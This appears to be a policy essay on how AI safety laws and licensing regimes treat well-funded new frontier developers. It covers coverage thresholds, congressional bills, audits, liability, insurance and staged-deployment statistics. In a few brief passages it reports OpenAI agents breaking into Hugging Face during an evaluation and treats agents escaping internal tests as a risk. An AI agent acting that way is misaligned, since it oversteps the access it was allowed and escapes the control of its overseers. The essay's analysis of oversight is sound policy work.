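A developer that did not sign the accord, such as Microsoft, SSI or the invented start-up, has no obligations under it. It is still subject to the same state and European laws as the signatories, and anyone it harms can sue. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a start-up that has spent most of its money may be unable to pay damages.

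Signing doesn't create a legal duty either, but it makes a company easier to embarrass, because reporters can ask each of the six signatories on January 1 who its auditor is.

### The same model at two companies

The table compares the two companies' obligations for their models, assuming the established developer has signed the accord and both have signed the European code.

| Regime | When it applies | Start-up | Established developer |
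|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Basic report at release; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | The same, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 2027 | Basic report at release; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements | The same, plus the heavier Californian duties on frameworks and risk, a disclosure statement and a share of costs; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
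| Illinois | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Basic report at release; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements; whistleblower protection | The same, plus a disclosure statement and fees in 2027, then a framework and a yearly outside audit; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks; framework; full risk assessment with outside evaluators; incident reports; fines up to €15 million | The same, but earlier models may replace some outside evaluation; fines up to 3 per cent of turnover |
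| Federal testing | Voluntary | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Nothing | Safety team, auditor and timetable, then internal standards and a board review |

If the start-up released its model only in the United States, no law would require it to test for dangerous capabilities. It would probably run some tests anyway, as Thinking Machines did, because customers and investors expect them. But hurried or careless companies, which regulators most need to hear from, could legally skip the tests.

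### Revenue arrives late

The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so it takes effect with a delay. Suppose the start-up releases its model on March 1, 2027 and takes in $2 billion by the end of December. It stays outside the "large" category for all of 2027, even if it releases more models that year. The heavier duties begin on January 1, 2028, ten months after the first release, and the Illinois audit requirement follows at the end of March.

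Revenue is a useful criterion because tax returns and audited accounts make it easy to check, and because a company with no sales often has few users, so fewer people can misuse its model. But an open-weight model can have millions of users and bring in almost nothing. The number of users is also irrelevant to dangers that arise before any sale, such as the theft of weights or an agent that escapes from an internal test.

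The test also divides entrants oddly. It counts affiliates' revenue, so an AI subsidiary of Aramco would be classed as large with its first model above 10^26 FLOP. SSI would not be, even with $7 billion, unless a company with high revenue controlled it.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the start-up in the example is small only by revenue and isn't behind the frontier. The legislators anticipated part of the problem, acknowledging in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

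American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is fair for established developers, which must publish a framework that others can hold them to, but much weaker for start-ups, because the disclosures they are required to make omit nearly everything about safety.

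*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. It lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. Under the current coverage rules, the state receives the least information about the developers whose history it knows least, and it can't verify safety claims that those developers don't have to make.

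### Compute misses the cheap followers

The compute test covers the start-up from the day it begins a large enough training run, which is an advantage over a revenue test. But models can become more capable without crossing the threshold. Caputo argues that laws based on compute assume that larger training runs are the main source of progress, whereas developers now also gain a lot from letting a model "reason" for longer while it answers. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs. That disappointment may not have lasted, but a threshold on training compute still doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer.

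Efficiency matters more for newcomers, because they usually reach a given capability after the leaders and can do it with less. Suppose the compute needed to match the start-up's model halves every year. A company that starts *t* years later then needs

2 × 10^26 × 2^(−*t*) FLOP.

After 13 months the figure is about 9.4 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. That company would have no obligations under the three state laws, although its model could do everything the start-up's can. The figure would stay above the European threshold for a little over four years. LawAI, a legal research group, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) both warn that more efficient training could make such thresholds obsolete.

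A developer can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and retrains it probably isn't covered either. California's law counts the original training run towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

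Even honest companies may count compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. States whose laws have identical wording could answer these questions differently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the compute or revenue line. A start-up has little reason to stay below the compute line, because the expensive duties begin only at the revenue line.

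Caputo also points out that the European Commission's power to classify models works best when the Commission already knows which few companies to watch. It can decide quickly about a new OpenAI model, but a regulator that relies on a general sense of which companies matter will be slow to notice a new developer it has never heard of.

### What a spending test would catch

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a test based on a company's research spending would keep covering the few companies at the frontier even if the technology changed, and regulators wouldn't have to constantly redefine what counts as a dangerous model. Rules for insurers and financial firms already apply at the company level, partly because their products change so quickly.

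Under their sample trigger of $1 billion a year, the start-up would have the same status as the established developer if it spent a third of its $3 billion in one year. If it spread the money evenly over four years, it would spend $750 million a year and fall below the trigger. A trigger of $500 million would cover it in both cases and still exempt almost every other start-up in the world.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The start-up would almost certainly have qualified. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 139 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $280 million,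 and the hourly price would have to fall by almost two-thirds to bring the run below $100 million. The amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test, which released well-funded start-ups from the heavier duties.

The change made New York's law consistent with California's, which helps every company somewhat. But it removed the only American test that would have treated the start-up like an established developer from its first model.

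A spending test also has faults. Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares, and a chipmaker or cloud provider may invest by supplying computing power, so someone has to value both. Someone also has to decide which research counts as general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for raising technical questions of this sort, and their own proposal would replace some of them with accounting questions. These are probably easier, because tax authorities and auditors deal with similar ones every year, but a private company doesn't publish its accounts.

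A spending test also misses developers that get strong results cheaply. For example, a company that distilled a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a budget of $100 million would have too little revenue, compute and spending to meet any of the American tests, whatever its model could do. The European compute threshold would cover that model, but a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be covered only if the Commission classified it on the basis of its capabilities.

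A simpler change would cover the start-up with $3 billion. A state could define a large developer as one that meets either the revenue test or a spending test, which would keep the easy check for established companies and also catch rich newcomers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, so the department could consider this one. Its instructions are to make "large frontier developer" fit "well-resourced" companies and to prefer tests that outsiders can verify. A test of money raised might meet both aims better than a test of spending, since companies usually announce their large funding rounds.

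## What should a licence ask of a developer with no record?

Under the state laws, a new developer can train and release a model as long as it publishes a short report and discloses serious incidents. A licensing requirement would make it wait for permission, so a regulator would have to decide what evidence to accept from a company with no track record.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first government summit on AI safety in 2023. The political mood then changed, and American states settled on published safety frameworks. In December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff brought licensing back to Congress with a bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

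### The company, the training run and the release

A government can license the company, each large training run or each release. The table shows what each licence could catch in a newcomer.

| Permission covers | What an inspector can examine | Problem it could catch | Problem it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Managers, money, plans for testing and closing down | Nobody has the authority to stop a release | A well-run company trains a dangerous model |
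| A training run | Computing facilities, security, forecasts of what the model will do | Thieves could copy the weights as soon as they exist | The model learns something nobody forecast |
| A release | The finished model | The model gives useful help with a cyberattack | An agent escapes during internal tests |

A release licence is the easiest to justify because officials can test an actual model. But it comes too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a release licence would not have covered that incident. A new developer's staff are also least experienced in the months before its first release.

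A company licence works like a bank charter. It can address the weaknesses that Stinchcombe described, such as undefined jobs, but the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot suggests that a licence should not replace tests of the product.

### How a licence would work, step by step

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could involve licensing or a supervisory body that punishes violations afterwards. They worry about both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. An excessive burden would affect a new entrant first, because it has no revenue or compliance department.

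One of the stricter standards suggested for the future is to avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. This is hard to apply to a new developer, which has no previous generation. Its first model is an enormous jump from anything the company has built before, but usually no jump beyond the best models already on the market, since the company is catching up. Comparison with the market is better for judging the danger to the public, but an inspector should still take into account that the company's employees have never handled a model this strong.

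*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a fuller scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme covers any model that a developer plans to train above a large compute threshold. Before training, the developer must get a Training Authorization by submitting details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its capabilities will grow. The regulator must also verify the agreed safety and security measures before granting the authorization.

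During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans an experiment for each one to show that the model meets it. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

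The capability estimates are the most useful part of this for judging a newcomer. *Certified Safe* recommends measuring capabilities at checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model, to find out how predictable training is. Suppose a start-up forecasts that its model will solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, and it solves 60 per cent. The regulator has learned, months before any release, that the company doesn't understand what it is building. Several accurate forecasts in a row would give the company a small track record without exposing the public to the model. They would be weak evidence if the company had copied them from other developers' published results, so an inspector should ask how it made them.

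### What the bills in Congress would ask

Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. But they differ greatly in how they would treat a new developer.

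The FRONTIER Act, which has the longest history, sorts developers by size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the Act's sponsors turned a discussion draft into a bill in only seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The table gives the three tiers in the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

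| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Report at release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit, a disclosure statement and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also continuous assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

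The start-up with $3 billion and no sales would be in the lightest tier. In its release report, it would have to list any risk assessments it had made under its safety framework, but it wouldn't need a framework, so the list could be empty. A company like SSI could spend $7 billion and stay in this tier as long as it sold nothing.

Even so, the July text would require more of the start-up than California does. The start-up would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt. It could also be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so hiding an incident for a month could cost it $30 million. California's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

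The start-up would also count as large sooner under the FRONTIER bill, because revenue would be checked on the first day of every month rather than once a year, as in California. If the start-up released its model on March 1, 2027 and earned a steady $200 million a month, it would pass $50 million in just over a week and count as large on April 1, provided it had already spent $1 billion. With the law fully in force, its safety framework would be due 90 days later, at the end of June. California's heavier duties would begin the following January.

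The earlier draft was worse on this point. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it required $50 million in revenue even for the basic category, which would have left the start-up with no duties. Under the July text, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't adjust them to cover newcomers that reach the same capability with less compute.

An endorsement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, praises it for letting smaller innovators build technology without unnecessary federal red tape. This is a good reason to spare a company with ten employees, but a poor one if the company has billions of dollars. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill in November to let states exceed its requirements and to cover risks from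 AI that improves itself.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before each advanced model is released, with independent organisations doing the verification. Because approval is tied to the model, a new developer's first release would need it just as an established developer's would, unless the definition of an advanced model included a test of company size.

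The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This suits newcomers best because it doesn't depend on the company having good testers of its own.

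The draft would also let officials impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which raises the same difficulty for a first model as the standard on large jumps. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which is how long the start-up in the example took to go from its founding to a trained frontier model. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once.

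None of these is close to becoming law. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, and the Senate has been working on its own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block models, and override state laws.

### Experienced people and a test of the locks

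Under any of these designs, the regulator needs evidence other than a record. Bank regulators start with the managers, and an AI regulator could do the same by checking whether anyone at the company has run a dangerous-capability test, delayed a release or dealt with a break-in.

A good career shows that a person has seen the work done, but not what they did themselves or how they behaved when safety cost money. xAI and Mistral both hired from established developers and still got failing grades for safety. A famous founder can be especially misleading because reviewers may be less careful, as FDA reviewers seem to have been with prestigious drug companies.

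An interviewer could ask the developer's staff for examples of specific decisions they have made and confirm them with former colleagues. The licence should also name the person who can stop a release and require the company to tell the regulator when that person leaves. British banks have had a similar system since 2016. Their most senior managers need the regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities.

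A regulator can test a developer's security more easily than its character, and should do so before training, when there are no weights to steal. It could send a team to break in and copy a dummy file stored where the weights will go. If the team succeeds, the company can fix the weakness before the real weights exist. If the team fails, that is only weak evidence of good security. By the same calculation that applies to clean releases, five failed attempts are compatible with a 45 per cent chance that the next one would succeed. A foreign intelligence service may also be more skilled and patient than the test team, and the company may double its staff before training ends.

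How long the company took to notice the intruders may be the more revealing measurement. Even a secure company will eventually have a break-in, but if it notices within an hour, it can still protect its weights.

### A written argument for safety

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Suppose a start-up claims that its model won't give criminals significant help in attacking hospitals' computers. It could use test results to argue that the model isn't capable of giving that much help. Or it could concede that the model is capable and argue that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it this way.

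A new developer can write a safety case for its first model, and the format makes hidden assumptions easier to find. For instance, the argument that safeguards keep the model safe depends on users being unable to remove them. That assumption is false for an open-weight model, so the developer would have to find another argument or keep the weights private.

A safety case can mislead because the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed about a year before the fire, was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. A new developer has no long record to mistake for proof of safety, but it can copy another developer's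 safety case without understanding why each step held for that developer's model.

A regulator could guard against both errors by having a separate team write the strongest case against release. The regulator should then run its own test of whichever step looks weakest. This takes skilled staff, but less time than repeating all of the developer's tests.

### Auditors and certifiers

An outside auditor can see confidential documents and interview staff, but what an audit shows depends on what the auditor is asked to assess. The July FRONTIER text would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers would also need an auditor to judge whether the framework and their other precautions are good enough. A newcomer could easily pass the first kind of audit by promising very little in its framework.

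An auditor who arrives in a company's third month can confirm that it has a procedure for handling a theft but not that anyone follows it. American accountants who audit companies' data security issue one type of report on whether controls are well designed on a given date and another on whether they worked over several months. A regulator could accept the first type when it grants an AI licence and require the second within a year.

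*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes the trade group NetChoice, which fears that aggressive audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. The fear is reasonable for a start-up whose only asset may be a new training method. The FRONTIER text addresses it fairly well, because a developer could make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking copies, but couldn't refuse them access.

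A certifier goes further than an auditor by giving a verdict that others can rely on. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. A new developer approved by such a verifier would in effect be relying on the verifier's reputation.

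The developer usually pays the certifier, and a certifier that refuses too many customers may lose business to a more lenient rival. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

FRONTIER's sponsors anticipated some of this. Their text would require verifiers to report who funds them and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but accidents may be too rare to expose a lax verifier for years, and at first the verifiers would have no track record either. I therefore expect private certificates to be most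 useful for narrow questions, such as whether the weights are secure, and least useful as a substitute for the government's own decision.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit is weak

Lawsuits are a limited substitute for licences because a company can't pay victims more than it has. Some people would still prefer them, since a developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes should take care without an official telling it to. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem of companies that can't pay in full in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after defendants too poor to pay what a court orders.

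Suppose an accident with a new model would do $10 billion of damage. An extra round of testing costs $40 million and lowers the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The expected damage falls by 0.006 × $10 billion, or $60 million, so the testing is worth its price to society. But a developer that cares only about money will pay for it only if

cost of testing < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*A*, *H*),

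where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the testing, *A* is the developer's assets and *H* is the harm.

| Developer's assets | Expected saving from testing | Does it pay for the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $3 million | No |
| $3 billion | $18 million | No |
| $6 billion | $36 million | No |
| $10 billion or more | $60 million | Yes |

The break-even point is about $6.7 billion. Below that, the developer would rather take the risk, because the victims would bear most of the loss.

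These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for an accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that does the required testing owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Testing then removes the whole 1 per cent risk of paying, and the break-even point drops to $4 billion. Shavell showed that negligence rules have this advantage more generally. The start-up with $3 billion would still lose money by testing, because it would spend $40 million to avoid an expected $30 million in damages.

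Real founders also care about their reputations, and most don't want to hurt anyone. So the calculation shows only that lawsuits add less to poor companies' other motives for being careful, not that these companies will be reckless. An epidemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than any AI developer could pay, so the problem affects established developers too. But lawsuits may give a new developer too little reason to prevent even medium-sized accidents, which an established developer would have to pay for.

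The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would help victims if the developer had enough money to compensate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of another federal blueprint: liability is supposed to ensure that breaching the other duties has consequences, but the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later.

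### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. In the example, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover is $100 million without the extra testing and $40 million with it. A start-up that tests spends $80 million on testing and insurance combined, $20 million less than if it skipped the tests. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the testing was any good. If it can't, it will charge everyone the same and the start-up will again skip the tests.

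Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI disasters. They would probably cap cover far below $10 billion or refuse to sell it, so a law requiring that much cover would in effect ban new companies. A smaller policy is still informative, because an insurer with $200 million at stake will send its own inspectors. But a premium may be low only because the policy excludes the worst cases.

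The American nuclear industry solved part of this problem by sharing the risk. Each reactor site carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors contribute. A similar pool for AI would give established developers a reason to help newcomers improve their safety, but also a reason to keep them out, so established developers shouldn't decide who may join.

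A simpler requirement is a bond, a deposit that the company loses if it breaks a rule. A start-up couldn't post a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe, but it could post $50 million that it would lose for concealing an incident or turning away an inspector. The regulator can observe these violations without waiting for an accident. A bond shows that the company has money and something to lose, but not that it is competent. A company about to run out of money may decide that it will lose the deposit anyway.

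### If the newcomer collapses

Many entrants will fail, and licensing is a good time to settle what happens when they do, because the founders still want the regulator to grant them a licence. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial companions, shows some of what can go wrong.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement of the auction result, the service will keep running and the buyer will receive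 user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The Character.AI case illustrates how quickly a company can lose its value, although Character.AI was not a frontier developer and the public dispute was over private conversations, not dangerous weights. The winning bid was about 3 per cent of the company's former billion-dollar valuation. A valuation that looks like ample protection for victims when a company gets its licence may be worth very little by the time they sue. The case also suggests that outsiders have to intervene late and in a hurry when nobody has agreed in advance what a buyer may acquire.

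For a frontier developer, the plan should answer at least these questions:

- **Weights:** Who will hold them during the bankruptcy, who will delete spare copies, and which buyers would the regulator accept? The highest bidder could be a company with poor security or a front for a foreign government.
- **User data:** Which records will the company delete, and which can go to a buyer? Chats with a general-purpose model may contain medical details or a client's trade secrets.
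- **Monitoring:** Who will watch for misuse of a model that is still running, shut down agents that customers have left at work, and answer researchers who report a flaw?

The third question is the easiest to forget, since monitoring brings in no revenue and creditors have little reason to pay for it. It isn't expensive, though. A team of 30 people, each costing $500,000 a year, could keep the weights secure and the monitoring going for six months for $7.5 million. A start-up with $3 billion could set that aside on the day it got its licence. It should keep the reserve in a separate account that its creditors can't reach, or the reserve may be lost along with the rest of its money.

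An open-weight developer has less to secure because its weights are already public, but it should also arrange for someone to keep collecting reports of dangerous uses and publishing fixes. A university or an industry body could do this for a fee agreed beforehand.

The July FRONTIER text contains part of such a rule. A large developer would have to update its disclosure statement by the day it transferred ownership of a frontier model, so the government would know who had the weights. But the government would learn of the sale only when it happened, and a start-up without revenue wouldn't have to file the statement.

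### Would a licence protect the leaders?

The usual objection to licensing is that it helps companies that already have a licence. This is a serious concern, since new bank charters almost stopped after 2008. Several contributors to the 2023 licensing proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper states that its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A more recent example is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and *Politico* published in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because it treats any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier AI. Sacks has a point about the threshold, since that much compute costs about $14 million at the prices used earlier for the start-up's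 training run, and many young companies can afford that.

But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the same draft for being too weak and arguably making it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that wanted a licence to shut out its rivals would presumably write a demanding one, so the draft looks more like an attempt by an established developer to avoid strict control of its own releases. That should worry a regulator at least as much as barriers to entry do.

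The cost to an entrant depends mostly on how long the regulator takes. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is less than 1 per cent of the start-up's $3 billion. But if the company spends $100 million a month, a three-month wait costs it another $300 million, and its model may be out of date by the end. Published criteria and a firm deadline would therefore help a newcomer more than a discount on fees. A regime could exempt the smallest companies by setting its compute threshold well above 10^25, as long as officials could still call in a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

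Exempting existing developers would protect them much more clearly. Legislators are often tempted to do this because existing companies are organised and can lobby. When the United States set strict emission standards for new power stations in the 1970s, it exempted old ones, which gave their owners a reason to keep dirty plants running for decades. An AI law that licensed only new companies would likewise exempt the developers whose agents have caused the most serious known incidents.

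The transition to licensing can be simple because models are soon replaced. A law could let models already on the market stay there and require every developer to have a licence for any model it trains or releases after a fixed date. Within a year or so, few people would still be using the exempt models. An exemption for existing companies would not expire in this way, because it would also cover their new models.

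### Too few inspectors

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule forbidding release without approval would be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing body, allows. CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Suppose five established developers each release a model every two months, for a total of 30 a year. A team that needs six weeks per model can review eight or nine a year, so the agency would need four teams for those developers alone. Reviewers may also leave newcomers until last because they have a better idea of what to expect from companies they know.

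A licensing regime needs a rule for what happens when the regulator runs out of time. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug had caused birth defects. An overworked AI regulator will let dangerous models through if its silence counts as approval, and will bankrupt safe start-ups if its silence counts as refusal. One solution is to let the regulator extend its deadline once, provided it names a specific danger and gives its reasons in writing.

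The lack of standards is harder to fix than the lack of staff. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to design a reliable experiment to test each one. A regulator that can't specify its requirements may end up approving companies it likes. In a letter to the Senate, ARI and other groups say they want the government, not the companies, to set binding standards (ARI 2026). The lack of good tests makes that harder but no less necessary, because otherwise companies would grade themselves by standards they wrote.

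A government can introduce licences in stages. Inspectors already know how to check a manager's past, test a building's security and review a plan for closing a business, so a government could license companies and the security of training runs fairly soon, with an emergency power to stop a release. It could add approval for every release once it has adequate tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government staff might do the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors, though that argument gets weaker as more developers enter.

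### Developers out of reach

An American licence can cover what a Chinese company sells in America, though it can't stop the company from training a model in China. The FRONTIER text applies to any developer that operates in interstate or foreign commerce, so a foreign entrant that wanted American customers would need the same permission as a local one. Losing such a large market would be a penalty even if the company never paid a fine.

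Open-weight models are the exception, because if Moonshot published its weights in Beijing, anyone in California could download them that afternoon. A law could forbid cloud providers from hosting an unlicensed model and large businesses from using one. That would reduce ordinary commercial use, but criminals would still run their own copies.

This gap limits how strict a licence can usefully be. If an American start-up had to wait six months to release a model while a similar foreign one was free to download, users would switch and the public would be no safer. But the gap does not weaken the case for checks on security and internal testing. A developer in California whose weights are easy to steal, or whose agents can escape a test environment, is a danger to the people around it regardless of what its competitors in Beijing are doing.

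## Can staged deployment let a new developer earn trust?

A new developer applying for a licence can offer tests, interviews and plans, but it has no safety record. Staged deployment could give it one, though how much trust that record earns depends on how much a period without accidents proves.

### Thirty thousand quiet days

Suppose that each day on which one customer uses a model carries the same small chance *p* of a serious accident, independently of every other day. The formula that showed how little ten clean releases prove also works for days, and for large numbers it shrinks to a rule of thumb. After *n* days without an accident, at 95 per cent confidence,

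highest *p* compatible with the record ≈ 3 / *n*.

To show that the chance of an incident is below 1 in 10,000 per customer per day, the developer needs about 30,000 customer-days without one. Collecting them would take 82 years with one customer and a month with a thousand.

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

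Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion trouble-free hours, roughly the standard for critical aircraft systems, must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

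### Why growth is the risky step

Even odds for an equal period sounds tolerable until the company wants to grow. Suppose that every accident rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After *n* clean trials, the low rates have become more likely and the high ones less so. Averaging over all of them gives the chance that the next *m* trials will also be clean:

∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

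The table applies this to a developer with 1,000 clean customer-days.

| Further customer-days | Total use grows | Chance that they are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | by a tenth | 91% |
| 1,000 | twofold | 50% |
| 3,000 | fourfold | 25% |
| 9,000 | tenfold | 10% |
| 99,000 | a hundredfold | 1% |

When a company goes from a thousand testers to the general public, total use of its model may grow a hundredfold within days. A pilot without safety incidents would then provide almost no evidence about the model's safety in the weeks that follow.

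Growing in small steps, from 1,000 days to 2,000, then to 4,000 and so on, gives the same chance of reaching 100,000 without an accident as going there at once, because the probabilities for each step multiply to the same number. Smaller steps still help because the first accident is likely to happen while fewer people are using the model, and the company can stop and look for the cause. This benefit is large if the accident is a leaked customer database but much smaller if it is an epidemic.

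### Starting from more than ignorance

The calculation above is too pessimistic in assuming that, at the outset, a model that causes an accident every second day is at least as plausible as one that causes an accident every thousand years. Nobody would release a model they knew so little about. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, assume that the regulator starts with some evidence of safety, such as good test results and a careful design.

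Their method asks the regulator for one number, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. It makes no assumption about how dangerous a fault would be if there was one, and looks for the kind of fault that would make the forecast worst. Suppose the regulator is 82 per cent sure that there is no fault, and the system has run for a month without an accident. A fault that caused frequent accidents would probably have shown itself by now, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for another month. The worst case is in between, a fault with a 47.5 per cent chance of staying hidden in any one month. The chance that such a fault exists, stays hidden in the first month and causes an accident in the second is

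0.18 × 0.475 × 0.525 ≈ 0.045.

The chance of a clean first month was 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475, or about 0.906. Dividing the chance of a clean first month followed by an incident in the second by this figure gives a 5 per cent risk for the coming month. So the regulator can be at least 95 per cent confident that a second month of the same use will also be clean.

Bishop and colleagues worked out how sure the regulator must be at the start to allow other amounts of further use.

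| Further use, compared with all use so far | Initial confidence needed for a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| As much again | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as much | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the regulator must be nearly as confident before the pilot as it wants to be afterward, so the pilot adds little. The method is most useful for modest growth, where a short clean period considerably strengthens an initial belief that is only fairly strong.

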